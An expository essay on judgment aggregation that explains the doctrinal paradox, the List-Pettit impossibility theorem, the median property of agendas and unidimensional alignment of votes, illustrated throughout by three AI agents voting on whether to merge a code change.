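# When majority voting on connected propositions is consistent and strategy-proof

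## How consistent voters can produce an inconsistent majority verdict

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on connected propositions into group judgments. A panel of judges faces this task when it rules on both the elements of a claim and the claim itself, and so do expert panels, company boards and promotion committees. The obvious method is to take a majority vote on each proposition, but the majority judgments can be inconsistent even when every member's judgments are consistent.

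A team of AI agents that votes this way runs the same risk. Suppose three agents review a software change. They vote on p, "it does what was asked", on q, "it is secure", and on r, "merge it", which means adding the change to the shared code. They all accept, without a vote, a standing policy that r holds exactly when p and q both hold. An agent's views can then take only four forms. Written as three digits in the order p, q, r, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, they are 111, 100, 010 and 000.

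Let the agents vote as follows.

| | p: does what was asked | q: secure | r: merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The team's verdict is 110, meaning that the change does what was asked and is secure, but the team should not merge it. No agent holds this combination of views, and none could without violating the policy. The verdict is also useless in practice, because the team rejects the developer's change while finding nothing wrong with it.

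Agents 1 and 2 accept p, and Agents 1 and 3 accept q, so both propositions win a majority. But r fails because only Agent 1 accepts both p and q and therefore votes to merge. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, describes the general pattern, in which a different majority supports each condition but only a minority supports both. This can happen in any group of three or more, except a group of four, where any two majorities share at least half the members. In a team of 101 agents, if 34 vote 111, 34 vote 100 and 33 vote 010, p gets 68 votes and q gets 67, but r gets only 34.

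Let a, b and c be the numbers of agents who vote 111, 100 and 010, out of an odd total n. The majority verdict is the inconsistent 110 exactly when a + b and a + c both exceed n/2 and a does not. This requires at least one agent of each of these three kinds. Three agents can fill in their ballots in 64 ways, and six of those produce the inconsistent verdict, all of them reorderings of the ballots in the table above. With five agents, 150 of the 1,024 ways do. These counts are not probabilities, because agents who read the same code do not pick their answers at random.

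With three conditions, a majority can accept each condition even though every voter rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so every condition wins two votes to one, but all three employees vote against the sacrifice. If the code-review policy also required the change to come with tests, the agents could unanimously refuse the merge even though a majority judged each condition to be met.

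### The doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma

Legal scholars started the modern discussion. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) imagined a defendant appealing his conviction on two grounds, that the police coerced his confession and that the jury was improperly selected. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. If the court votes ground by ground, each ground loses two to one and the conviction stands. Yet two of the three judges believe the trial was defective, and either would have reversed the conviction if deciding alone. Kornhauser and Sager found that outcome unfair, though they acknowledged that voting issue by issue might keep a court's rulings more coherent over time. The appeal has the opposite structure to the code review, since one good ground is enough to reverse a conviction, whereas a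 merge needs both conditions.

Later writers mostly use a breach-of-contract case with the same pattern of votes as the code review. The defendant is liable exactly when there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge says yes to both, one says yes only to the contract, and one says yes only to the breach. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, use this case and call the problem the "doctrinal paradox", because legal doctrine ties the issues to the outcome. According to List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, Kornhauser introduced the name in 1992, and Vacca published a similar example in 1921.

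The lawyers saw the puzzle as a choice between two procedures. Under the premise-based procedure, a court votes on the issues and lets doctrine determine the outcome. Under the conclusion-based procedure, it votes only on the outcome. The code-review votes lead to merging the change under the premise-based procedure and rejecting it under the conclusion-based one. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, suggested that judges should choose the procedure by a "metavote", after discussing questions such as whether the outcome or the rationale matters more in the case.

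Pettit renamed the problem the "discursive dilemma". He preferred "discursive" because the problem does not depend on legal doctrine and can arise in any group that bases its judgments on reasons, and "dilemma" because the group faces a hard choice and not, strictly, a paradox. People's understanding of the problem changed along with its name. List points out that the majority judgments in the court case are inconsistent taken together, whether or not the propositions are sorted into premises and conclusions. This more general version is the one that matters for a team that votes on all of p, q and r, because the vote gives the team a single set of contradictory judgments rather than two rival answers to choose between.

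Voting on r alone, without considering the reasons, is right for some decisions. Kornhauser and Sager give the example of three friends choosing a restaurant, who should go where two of them want to go, whatever their motives. The friends are expressing preferences, which can differ without anyone being wrong. Whether a change is secure, however, is a matter of judgment, so if two agents disagree about it, one of them is mistaken. A developer who has to repair a rejected change also needs to know which condition it failed, and a vote on r alone doesn't show that.

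### The terms, applied to the code review

The agenda consists of the propositions up for a vote and their negations. The code-review agenda has six members: p, q, r, not-p, not-q and not-r. The policy linking r to p and q is not on the agenda. List treats such a link as part of the logic, so a set of propositions is consistent only if they can all be true together while the link holds.

A judgment set contains the propositions on the agenda that a member, or the group, accepts. It is complete if it includes a yes or no answer on every proposition, so an agent who accepts p and q but returns no answer on r has an incomplete judgment set. A judgment set is consistent if everything in it can be true together. Three yes-or-no answers allow eight complete judgment sets. Four of them (110, 101, 011 and 001) are inconsistent under the policy, so a consistent reviewer can return only the other four.

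A profile is the list of all members' judgment sets in one vote, here (111, 100, 010). Under proposition-wise majority voting, the group accepts a proposition exactly when more than half the members accept it. With an odd number of members and complete judgment sets, there are no ties, so the group's judgment set is also complete, but it may be inconsistent.

A minimal inconsistent set is a set of propositions that cannot all be true, but could be if any one of them were dropped. The important one on this agenda is {p, q, not-r}. In the failing profile, each agent rejects a different member of this set and consistently accepts the other two. The agent who votes 111 rejects not-r, the one who votes 100 rejects q, and the one who votes 010 rejects p. Each member therefore gets two votes out of three, so the majority accepts the whole inconsistent set. The set {p, not-q, r} is inconsistent but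 not minimal, because not-q and r are inconsistent even without p.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that a large family of rules has the same defect as majority voting. Their theorem applies to any agenda with at least two separate propositions, such as p and q, together with the proposition that both hold and its negation. In the code review, r serves as the proposition that both hold. On such an agenda, no rule that always gives the group a complete and consistent judgment set can meet all of the following conditions.

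1. Unrestricted domain, which List and Pettit call "universal domain": the rule must give a verdict for every possible profile of complete and consistent judgment sets, however awkward.
2. Anonymity: if two agents swap their judgment sets, the verdict stays the same. A lead reviewer whose vote counts for more would violate this.
3. Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition. A team that derives r from its verdicts on p and q violates this, and so does a team that demands more votes for "secure" than for "does what was asked".

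(The original statement also requires deductive closure, meaning that the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts. The paper defines consistency more weakly than here, and closure makes up the difference.)

The failing profile illustrates why a different threshold does not help. In it, p, q and not-r each have two supporters out of three. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group must treat propositions with equal support alike, so it accepts all three or rejects all three. Accepting them gives the familiar contradiction. If the group must take a side on every proposition, rejecting them means accepting not-p, not-q and r, which is also inconsistent because it says that the team should merge a change that does the wrong thing and is insecure. List and Pettit note that ties do not explain the result, since the theorem also holds for odd numbers of voters.

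In Condorcet's voting paradox, three voters who rank three options can produce majorities for x over y, for y over z and for z over x. List shows that this is a case of the same phenomenon, with propositions such as "x is preferable to y" on the agenda. The economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem generalises Condorcet's paradox much as the List-Pettit theorem generalises the doctrinal paradox. However, List and Pettit (2004) compared the two theorems in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* and concluded that neither follows straightforwardly from the other.

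A group can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of its conditions, but most of the options mean abandoning simple majority voting. List reports a result by Pauly and van Hees that giving up anonymity leaves only dictatorships, in which one agent's judgment set always becomes the team's. If the group gives up systematicity, it can use the premise-based procedure, which is always consistent in the code review but merges the change against the votes of two of the three agents. It can also give up completeness and require a supermajority. List shows that any threshold above two thirds guarantees consistency when the largest minimal inconsistent set has three members. With three agents, though, such a threshold requires unanimity, and on the failing profile the team would accept nothing, neither p nor not-p, a stalemate that List identifies as the drawback of this solution.

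Someone who wants to keep majority voting on every proposition has to check instead whether the theorem's assumptions hold. The theorem assumes that the propositions on the agenda are connected in a certain way and that every consistent profile can occur. Either assumption can be false for a particular team.

One way to avoid inconsistent majority verdicts is to choose an agenda of propositions on which consistent voters can never produce one. An agenda guarantees this exactly when it has the median property, meaning that no minimal inconsistent set of its propositions has more than two members. List doubts that groups can restrict themselves this way, because they would have to avoid every problem of any complexity. He is surely right about courts, since the law determines which questions bear on liability. But whoever sets up a team of AI agents also chooses the propositions they vote on,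 and can sometimes choose different ones.

The other way to avoid an inconsistent verdict is to rely on the votes falling into a pattern. List and Pettit call unrestricted domain "scarcely contestable" if a procedure is to be completely satisfactory, yet relaxing it is the first of their six ways out. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that the majority verdict is consistent whenever the votes show unidimensional alignment, meaning that the members can be placed in a single order where, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side of all its opponents. This protects consistency less securely than a good agenda does, because it lasts only while the votes keep to the pattern. List says that whether they do is an empirical question about the group, and he thinks expert panels may be more homogeneous than large,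 mixed electorates. Agents built from one model may be more homogeneous still, though not necessarily in the way that alignment requires.

### The order of the checks

Anyone deciding whether a team of agents may vote proposition by proposition should first check the agenda, the set of propositions to be voted on. If the agenda passes, no combination of votes can produce a contradiction. The code-review agenda fails because of {p, q, not-r}, so consistency depends on whether the votes the team will actually cast stay within a safe pattern.

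The next check is whether the vote is strategy-proof, and under what assumption about the agents' preferences. This matters even on a perfect agenda, because a consistent verdict is of little use if agents can get a result they prefer by misreporting their judgments. The check after that is how the team's members were built and prompted. This determines whether there is any reason to expect patterned votes before the voting starts, or only a hope that the agents will vote as they have before. The last check is how far a single agent can move the verdict, and whether it can make the verdict inconsistent, if its votes break the pattern through error, a different underlying model or intent.

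## Checking the propositions for the median property

For a team with an odd number of members, three or more, majority voting on each proposition gives a consistent verdict on every profile exactly when the agenda has the median property, meaning that no minimal inconsistent set contains more than two propositions. Nehring and Puppe (2010), in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, credit the theorem to an article they published in 2007. They add that mathematicians had already proved a result broadly equivalent to half of it, that the median property is sufficient for consistency.

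### Why two is the limit

If an agenda has the median property, the majority verdict is consistent. An inconsistent verdict would have to contain a minimal inconsistent set of one or two propositions. A single proposition that contradicts itself can't win, because no consistent agent accepts it. That leaves a pair, such as "merge" and "not secure", each accepted by more than half the agents. Any two majorities overlap, so at least one agent would have accepted both. That agent's judgments would then be inconsistent, which the setup rules out.

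For the other direction, suppose the agenda has a minimal inconsistent set of three or more propositions. In *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014) show how to build a profile with an inconsistent majority outcome from any such set. The following is a slight variant of their construction. Let x and y be two propositions in the set. One group of (n − 1)/2 agents rejects x and accepts the rest of the set, and another group of (n − 1)/2 rejects y and accepts the rest. The one remaining agent rejects some other member of the set and accepts everything else in it. All these ballots are possible, because a minimal inconsistent set becomes consistent when any one member is removed. Now x and y each have (n + 1)/2 votes and every other member has at least n − 1, so a majority accepts each proposition in the inconsistent set.

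With three agents and the set {p, q, not-r}, this is the failing profile from the code review. With seven agents, three vote 010, three vote 100 and one votes 111. The team finds by four votes to three that the change does what was asked, and by the same margin that it is secure, but votes six to one against merging it.

Each consistent judgment set can be written as a string of 0s and 1s. Mathematicians call the majority verdict of three strings their median, a term from geometry, because it lies between every two of them, meaning that wherever two strings agree, the verdict agrees with them. A collection of strings that contains the median of any three of its members is a median space. An agenda has the median property exactly when its consistent judgment sets form a median space, so one way to test an agenda is to check that every three of its consistent judgment sets have a consistent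 median. The code review has four consistent judgment sets, which form four triples. Three of the triples have a consistent median, but the median of 111, 100 and 010 is 110, which is not consistent, so the agenda lacks the median property.

### Counting votes in even teams and under supermajorities

The same reasoning works for any team size and any threshold. Let a team of n members accept a proposition when at least m of them accept it, and take a minimal inconsistent set of k propositions. If all k win, then at most n − m members reject each one, so the ballots contain at most k(n − m) rejections of propositions in the set. But every consistent member has to reject at least one of them, which makes at least n rejections. So all k can win only if

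k(n − m) ≥ n.

Whenever the inequality holds, the group can accept all k propositions in a minimal inconsistent set. This happens if the members are divided among the k propositions, with no more than n − m assigned to each, and each member rejects only their assigned proposition. A threshold m is therefore safe exactly when m is greater than n − n/k, where k is the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set on the agenda. Endriss and colleagues state this rule and attribute it to Dietrich and List's *Judgment aggregation by quota rules* (2007).

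The table gives the smallest safe number of votes.

| Members | Largest set has 2 | Largest set has 3 | Largest set has 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

The column for sets of two gives a bare majority, as in the median theorem. The row for four members explains why a team of four escaped the problem in the code review. A majority of four is three, so each winning proposition can have only one opponent. For three winning propositions to be inconsistent, all four agents would have to reject at least one of them, but there is room for only three opponents. In a team of six, a majority is four, so each proposition can have two opponents. That is enough for an inconsistent result, as when two agents vote 111, two vote 100 and two vote 010. The theorem is restricted to odd teams because of this difference.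 *Safety of the Agenda*, a set of lecture slides (Endriss 2022), states it for any team of three or more, but a team of four is an exception if the largest set has three members.

Four reviewers can tie, though. Of the 256 ways they can vote on p, q and r, 168 split the team two to two on at least one proposition. For example, if two agents vote 111, one votes 100 and one votes 010, the team accepts p and q by three to one but ties on r, so it takes no position on a merge that its own findings require. The protection against contradiction also ends if the policy adds a condition, such as requiring tests before a merge. The minimal inconsistent set then has four propositions, so each of the four agents can reject a different one and produce the contradiction again.

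A supermajority rule has much the same drawback. On the code-review agenda, a team of seven needs a threshold of five votes to guarantee consistency. If three agents vote 111, two vote 100 and two vote 010, then p and q each get five votes, r gets three and not-r gets four. The team accepts that the change does what was asked and is secure, but can't decide whether to merge it. This is the stalemate List warned about, and it gets worse with more conditions. With six conditions and a merge decision, the largest set has seven members, so all seven agents would have to agree on a proposition for the team to accept it.

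Suppose the team must answer every question but can set a different quota for each. It accepts p if p gets at least m<sub>p</sub> votes and otherwise accepts not-p, with quotas m<sub>q</sub> and m<sub>r</sub> for q and r. Counting rejections in each minimal inconsistent set gives three requirements. The pair {r, not-p} requires m<sub>p</sub> ≤ m<sub>r</sub>, the pair {r, not-q} requires m<sub>q</sub> ≤ m<sub>r</sub>, and {p, q, not-r} requires m<sub>p</sub> + m<sub>q</sub> ≥ n + m<sub>r</sub>. Since m<sub>p</sub> ≤ m<sub>r</sub>, the third requirement implies that m<sub>q</sub> is n. By the same argument m<sub>p</sub> is n, and then so is m<sub>r</sub>. The team therefore accepts each of p, q and r only when the vote for it is unanimous, and otherwise accepts its negation. Nehring and Puppe report that this is the only rule for this agenda that treats voters alike, decides each proposition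 on its own votes and never rejects a proposition because it gained support. Under this rule, one doubtful agent is enough for the team to record a change as insecure.

### Working the test on particular agendas

One can check a small agenda for the median property without the theory by listing the pairs of propositions that cannot both hold, then writing out every complete set of answers that avoids all those pairs. The agenda has the median property exactly when each of these sets is consistent.

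For {p, q, r}, the only impossible pairs, apart from a proposition and its own negation, are r with not-p and r with not-q. Five answer sets avoid these pairs: 111, 110, 100, 010 and 000. The policy rules out 110 even though any two of its answers are compatible, so the agenda lacks the median property.

Without q, the agenda is {p, r}. The only impossible pair is r with not-p, and the answer sets that avoid it, in the order p, r, are 11, 10 and 00. All three are consistent, so the agenda passes. On the failing profile, the team accepts p by two votes to one and rejects r by two to one, which is consistent. But the contradiction disappears mainly because the team no longer votes on security. Under the policy, a change that does what was asked and should not be merged must be insecure, and two of the three agents think this one is secure.

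The guarantee is also specific to majority voting. If the team required all three votes to accept p but only two to accept r, and rejected any proposition that fell short, the ballots 11, 11 and 00 would make it accept r and reject p. Endriss and colleagues asked which agendas remain safe under any rule that treats agents alike, respects unanimity, accepts or rejects every proposition, and decides each one only by the votes on it. They found that these are essentially the agendas whose propositions are logically unrelated.

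Unconnected propositions trivially have the median property. If the team votes only on p and q, every combination of answers is possible, so the only minimal inconsistent sets are {p, not-p} and {q, not-q}.

Nested grades also have the median property and are a more useful example. Suppose the agents grade a defect by voting on "at least minor", "at least serious" and "at least critical". The possible answers are 000, 100, 110 and 111, and every impossible combination contains an impossible pair, such as "at least critical" with "not at least serious". If five agents judge a defect to be harmless, minor, serious, critical and critical, the three propositions get four, three and two votes, so the verdict is "serious", the middle agent's grade. In *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, Nehring and Puppe (2007) use nested propositions for academic hiring, of the form "the candidate receives at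 least j points", and observe that majority voting on them picks the median grade.

The wording of the propositions matters. Suppose the agents vote instead on four separate propositions, that the defect is harmless, minor, serious or critical. If three agents judge it minor, serious and critical respectively, each of those grades gets one vote and "harmless" gets none. The majority then rejects all four grades, which is inconsistent because exactly one must be true. With the nested questions, the same three opinions would have produced "serious". Averaging numerical grades is no substitute for the nested questions, because it can overrule a majority. If three agents score a change 10, 4 and 4 and the pass mark is 5, the mean is 6 and the change passes, although two of the three agents think it should fail.

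According to *Unanimity Overruled* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2013), in all successful agendas every link between propositions is a simple implication from one proposition to one other. "If it is at least critical, it is at least serious" is an example. So are "not both" and "at least one of the two", since each rules out a single pair of answers. In logical terms, one can write all the links as clauses of two literals, where a literal is a proposition or its negation and a clause is a list of literals of which at least one must be true. The code-review policy consists of three clauses. Two of them, "not-r or p" and "not-r or q", meet this condition. The third, "not-p or not-q or r", has three literals, and no set of two-literal clauses can replace it.

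### Conclusions that depend on two or more premises

The problem in the code review can also arise without the word "and". An agenda always fails the median property if it contains a conclusion and all the premises that settle it, and the conclusion depends on at least two of those premises. Nehring and Puppe prove this in their 2007 paper as a step toward a larger theorem, and there is a short argument for it.

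Call the conclusion c, and suppose that every minimal inconsistent set is a pair. If a consistent set of answers to the premises makes c true, adding not-c makes the set inconsistent, so it must then contain an inconsistent pair. The premise answers are consistent with each other, so the pair consists of not-c and one premise answer, and that answer alone guarantees c. Hence c is true only when at least one premise answer guarantees it on its own.

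It follows that c is inconsistent with the denials of all the sufficient answers taken together, and two of these propositions must also be inconsistent with each other. They cannot both be denials, because then one of the two answers would always hold and c would always be true. The pair is therefore c and the denial of a single answer. That answer is both sufficient and necessary for c, so c depends on only one premise.

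The argument does not require the premises to be independent, so it also covers the nested grades. The agents could safely add "block the release" if the policy were to block exactly when the defect is at least serious, but not if the policy also depended on a separate vote on how many users the defect affects.

How badly such an agenda fails depends on the form of the policy. The larger theorem covers rules that decide each proposition on its own votes and never count extra support against it. If exactly one combination of premises makes the conclusion true, or exactly one makes it false, as with "and", "or" and "if–then", such a rule can still share power, but only by requiring unanimity among some group of voters, with a fixed default when they disagree. For any other policy that uses all its premises, the only such rules are dictatorships. This includes ordinary-looking policies such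 as "Merge if the change does what was asked and is either secure or switched off by default". It also includes hiring a candidate whose research and teaching scores add up to at least 10, when the committee votes separately on every grade.

### How hard the check is

Endriss and colleagues proved that deciding whether an agenda has the median property is complete for the complexity class Π₂ᵖ, one level above the class that contains the NP-complete problems. Computer scientists generally believe that no efficient method works for every agenda. The extra difficulty comes from two layers of search, because confirming that an agenda passes requires considering every inconsistent subset and finding within it an inconsistent subset of at most two propositions. A failure is easier to confirm once someone has found a set that demonstrates it. A satisfiability solver, a program that decides whether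 formulas can all be true together, can show in one call that the whole set is inconsistent and in further calls that each member and each pair is consistent.

This result matters little for a team of agents with a short ballot, because it concerns how the work grows as agendas get larger. Ten propositions have 1,024 complete sets of answers and twenty have about a million. A computer can easily go through that many by the pair method if it can quickly tell whether each set is consistent. For larger agendas, Endriss and colleagues suggest solvers for quantified Boolean formulas, and they pass on a reviewer's suggestion of answer-set programming, another technique for hard logical search. They also argue that a system of software agents may face the question for many different agendas. A team that writes its own ballot for every task would, so it needs an automatic check.

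A bigger practical worry is that a solver can use only the links that someone has written down. "It does what was asked" and "it is secure" count as independent in the code review. If the developer asked for a login page that keeps intruders out, they are not independent, but the solver can't detect this unless someone adds the link.

### Redesigning an agenda that fails

The simplest repair is the premise-based procedure, in which the agents vote only on p and q, which are unconnected, and the policy determines r. It may also produce better answers. The survey *Judgment aggregation* (List and Puppe 2007) describes work by Bovens and Rabinowicz and by List on cases in which each premise is true or false independently of the others. In these cases, voting on the premises gave more reliable decisions than voting on the conclusion over a broad range of assumptions.

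The team gives up the agents' own judgment about merging, but with two premises, at least one agent must favour any change that is merged. A majority accepted each premise, and any two majorities share a member, who accepts both premises and so must favour the merge. Nehring and colleagues show that this guarantee fails once a minimal inconsistent set has four members, as with the three employees who all voted against the pay sacrifice. A team with three or more conditions should expect to sometimes merge a change that every agent wanted to reject.

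Removing a premise from the ballot instead leaves the agenda {p, r}, but, as described earlier, the team's decision may rest on a reason that most of its members reject.

A team can also keep all three propositions and vote on them in a fixed order, accepting the majority's answer to each unless earlier answers have already settled it. The verdict is always consistent, but it can depend on the order, which gives whoever sets the order influence over the result. On the failing profile, taking p and q first leads to 111, so the team merges. Taking p and r first leads to 100, and taking q and r first leads to 010. Nehring and colleagues prove that the order can affect the verdict unless the agenda has the median property, in which case majority voting on each proposition is already consistent without a fixed order.

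Changing the policy is a more radical option. Suppose p and q become necessary for a merge but no longer sufficient. An agent may then consistently find a change correct and secure and still vote against it, perhaps because it duplicates existing code. This removes the clause with three literals and makes 110 a legitimate answer, so the agenda passes. But a developer can still receive the verdict that made the original vote useless, a rejection with no fault found, because the policy now permits it.

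The team can also loosen the policy in the opposite direction, so that p and q together require a merge but a merge doesn't require both. This agenda still has a minimal inconsistent set of three, but the team can now decide r by simple majority if it demands at least three quarters of the votes before affirming p or q. List and Puppe give an example with the same quotas, in which a cabinet decides by majority whether to cut emissions but needs three quarters to endorse either of the reasons for doing so. They note that rules of this kind can't use majority voting on the conclusion if the premises fully determine it. Under these quotas, though, the code review team would often decline to call a change secure when most of its members think it is.

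Sometimes the team can ask different questions about the same opinions, as it did with the nested grades. Nehring and Puppe give an example with rankings that allow ties. If voters decide for each pair of options whether one is at least as good as the other, every rule of the kind they study is a dictatorship. If voters instead decide for each group of options whether it consists of exactly those ranked no higher than some particular option, majority voting is always consistent. Nehring and Puppe leave readers to judge whether this solves Arrow's problem. The result seems less impressive when applied to Condorcet's three voters, who rank the options a, b, c, then b, c, a, then c, a, b. All three voters accept the group containing every option, but each other group gets at most one vote, so the majority declares a three-way tie, which is consistent but ranks no option above another.

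For the code review, voting on p and q and deriving r seems the best of these options when the policy is firm and has only two conditions. A team that needs a majority decision on each of the three questions has to keep the agenda that fails the median property and rely on its votes falling into a safe pattern.

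## Checking the votes for unidimensional alignment

In *Majority voting on restricted domains*, Dietrich and List (2010) reviewed the patterns of votes known to guarantee a consistent majority verdict and found only one, List's unidimensional alignment. A team is aligned if its members can stand in a single row, called a structuring order, in which each proposition's supporters are all on one side of its opponents. A unanimous answer meets the condition automatically because one side is empty.

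List illustrates the condition with five members who vote on P, Q, R and the rule that R holds exactly when P and Q both do. Unlike the policy in the code review, the rule is itself put to a vote, so Member 3 can consistently accept R and reject P by also rejecting the rule.

| | Member 3 | Member 2 | Member 5 | Member 4 | Member 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
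| R | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R exactly when P and Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answer changes only once in each row of the table. The direction and position of the change can differ between propositions.

No order of the three voters in the failing profile from the code review puts the votes for and against each proposition on opposite sides. With 111 in the middle, the only vote for r falls between two votes against it. With 100 in the middle, the only vote against q falls between two votes for it, and with 010 in the middle, the only vote against p falls between two votes for it.

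A code-review profile is aligned exactly when at least one of the ballots 111, 100 and 010 is missing. If all three occur, no ordering of the agents satisfies alignment. If one is missing, the remaining ballots fit one of the orders 111, 100, 000, or 111, 010, 000, or 100, 000, 010. All three occur in 390 of the 1,024 ways that five agents can vote, but only 150 of those produce a contradiction. Alignment is therefore sufficient for consistency but not necessary, as List acknowledges. Weaker conditions also suffice, such as value-restriction, which requires every minimal inconsistent set to contain two propositions that no agent accepts together.

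### The median member's judgment set wins

Suppose an aligned team has an odd number n of members, standing in a structuring order. The median member has (n − 1)/2 members on each side. If the median member accepts a proposition, its opponents can't be on both sides, because alignment rules out a supporter standing between two opponents. So everyone on at least one side also accepts it, and with the median member they cast (n + 1)/2 votes, a majority. If the median member rejects the proposition, the same argument gives a majority against it.

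The team therefore accepts exactly the propositions that the median member accepts. Its verdict is consistent because the median member's judgments are consistent. In List's table the median is Member 5, who rejects P, Q and R and accepts the rule. P and Q each get two of the five votes, R gets one and the rule gets four, so the majority does the same.

This proof doesn't depend on how the propositions are connected, so it works for any agenda. Besides consistency, it guarantees that at least one member holds the team's whole verdict and could explain it to the developer, which nobody could do with the verdict 110.

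A team with an even number of members, n, has two middle members, with (n − 2)/2 members on each side of the pair. If both middle members accept a proposition, everyone on at least one side of the pair accepts it too, which makes at least n/2 + 1 votes in favor. If either middle member rejects it, so does everyone on one side of that member, which makes at least n/2 votes against and prevents a majority. The team therefore accepts exactly the propositions that both middle members accept. These propositions can't contradict each other, because they all belong to a single member's judgment set, which is consistent.

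When the two middle members disagree on a proposition, everyone on one member's side votes yes and everyone on the other's votes no, so the vote is tied and the verdict has a gap. List calls a verdict "almost complete" if its only gaps come from ties. Suppose four agents vote 111, 111, 100 and 000 on p, q and r. The middle two, the second 111 and the 100, agree on p but disagree on q and r, so the team finds that the change does what was asked but takes no position on whether it is secure or should be merged.

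These gaps are less troublesome than the one in the earlier, unaligned team of four, which accepted p and q but tied on r. Under alignment, if the accepted propositions imply another one, both middle members accept it too, so the team does as well.

The team still has to break ties carefully. If it treats code as secure but doesn't merge when the vote is tied, the votes 111, 111, 100 and 000 lead to 110, the contradiction that alignment was supposed to prevent. List's solution is to side with the same middle member on every tied proposition, which gives either 111 or 100. This gives up strict systematicity, because q and not-q have two votes each and only one of them can win.

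### A test that works by hand

Trying every order of the members is slow, since even ten members can stand in more than three million orders. A quicker test works when all judgment sets are complete. We pick one member as a candidate for the end of the row and, for each other member, list the propositions on which the two differ, treating a proposition and its negation as one. The profile is aligned exactly when, for some candidate, the lists are nested, meaning that one of any two lists contains the other.

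To see why, suppose first that the profile is aligned, and take a member at one end of a structuring order. The answer to each proposition changes at most once along the order. Once a proposition enters the list of differences, it stays in the lists of all later members, so the lists are nested.

If the lists for some candidate are nested, we can order the members by putting the candidate first and then the others from shortest list to longest. Any proposition on one member's list is then on every later member's list too. So on each proposition, everyone before some point gives the same answer as the candidate and everyone after it gives the opposite answer, as alignment requires. This step needs complete judgment sets, because a member who could abstain would have a third way to answer.

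In List's table, with Member 3 as the candidate, the lists are as follows.

| Member | Differs from Member 3 on |
|---|---|
| Member 2 | R, the rule |
| Member 5 | Q, R, the rule |
| Member 4 | P, Q, R, the rule |
| Member 1 | P, Q, R, the rule |

Each list contains the one above it, so the profile passes, and the lists also recover List's order. The test would have failed with Member 5 as the candidate, because Member 2 differs from Member 5 only on Q and Member 4 differs from Member 5 only on P. That failure would mean only that Member 5 doesn't belong at an end of the order.

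The failing profile has three candidates. Compared with 111, the ballot 100 differs on q and r, and 010 differs on p and r. Compared with 100, the ballot 111 differs on q and r, and 010 differs on p and q. Compared with 010, the ballot 111 differs on p and r, and 100 differs on p and q. In each case, neither list contains the other, so the profile isn't aligned.

One can find the right candidate without trying every member, by picking any member and finding whoever differs from that member on the most propositions. In an aligned profile, the number of differences from the starting member never falls as one moves away from them along the row, so the most distant member either stands at an end or has the same judgment set as someone who does. If the test fails with that member as the candidate, it would fail with every other candidate too. In List's table, the member most distant from Member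 5 is Member 3, who differs on three propositions, while each of the others differs on one.

The test is simpler for three members with complete judgment sets, who are aligned exactly when at least one of them is never the lone dissenter on any proposition. Three members either agree or split two to one, and a two-to-one split violates the alignment condition only if the lone dissenter is in the middle of the order. A member who is never alone can therefore take the middle place, and that member's judgment set is the majority verdict. The failing profile has no such member, because 111 is alone on r, 100 is alone on q and 010 is alone on p.

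A team of any size is aligned if its members hold at most two distinct judgment sets between them. Members with one set can stand on the left and those with the other on the right, so any proposition that divides the team divides it between these two groups. The team adopts the larger group's judgment set. If the groups are equal in size, the team accepts only the propositions that both groups accept.

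Alignment depends on which judgment sets occur, not on how many members hold each one, so a large team can run the test on one representative of each. Sometimes the team can rule out alignment just by counting the distinct judgment sets. Each new judgment set along the row must change the answer to at least one proposition, and no proposition's answer can change twice, so an aligned profile on k propositions contains at most k + 1 distinct judgment sets. If a team votes on ten propositions and its members return twelve different judgment sets, the profile can't be aligned.

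### Measuring how far a profile is from alignment

A profile may fail the test because of one odd ballot or because the whole team is at odds. We can use the nested lists to tell these cases apart. Taking each distinct judgment set in turn as the candidate, we find the longest chain, meaning the collection of nested lists that covers the most members, counting the candidate and anyone who votes the same way. The members covered by the longest chain overall form the largest aligned sub-team, because every aligned sub-team has an end member whose lists form a chain, and every chain gives an aligned sub-team. The number of members left over is a natural measure of how far the profile is from alignment.

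Suppose seven agents review a change, and take 111 as the candidate.

| Ballot | Agents | Differs from 111 on |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 3 | nothing |
| 100 | 2 | q, r |
| 010 | 1 | p, r |
| 000 | 1 | p, q, r |

The chain through 111, 100 and 000 covers six agents, and the one through 111, 010 and 000 covers five. All three problematic ballots occur, so the full team of seven is unaligned and no chain can cover more than six. The distance is therefore one, reached by leaving out the agent who voted 010.

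A program can find the longest chain without checking every sub-team. It sorts the lists by length and, for each one, adds the number of members who hold it to the largest total among the shorter lists it contains. With d distinct judgment sets, there are d candidates, each requiring fewer than d² comparisons, so the work grows no faster than d³. The shortcut of trying only the most distant member doesn't apply here because it requires the whole profile to be aligned.

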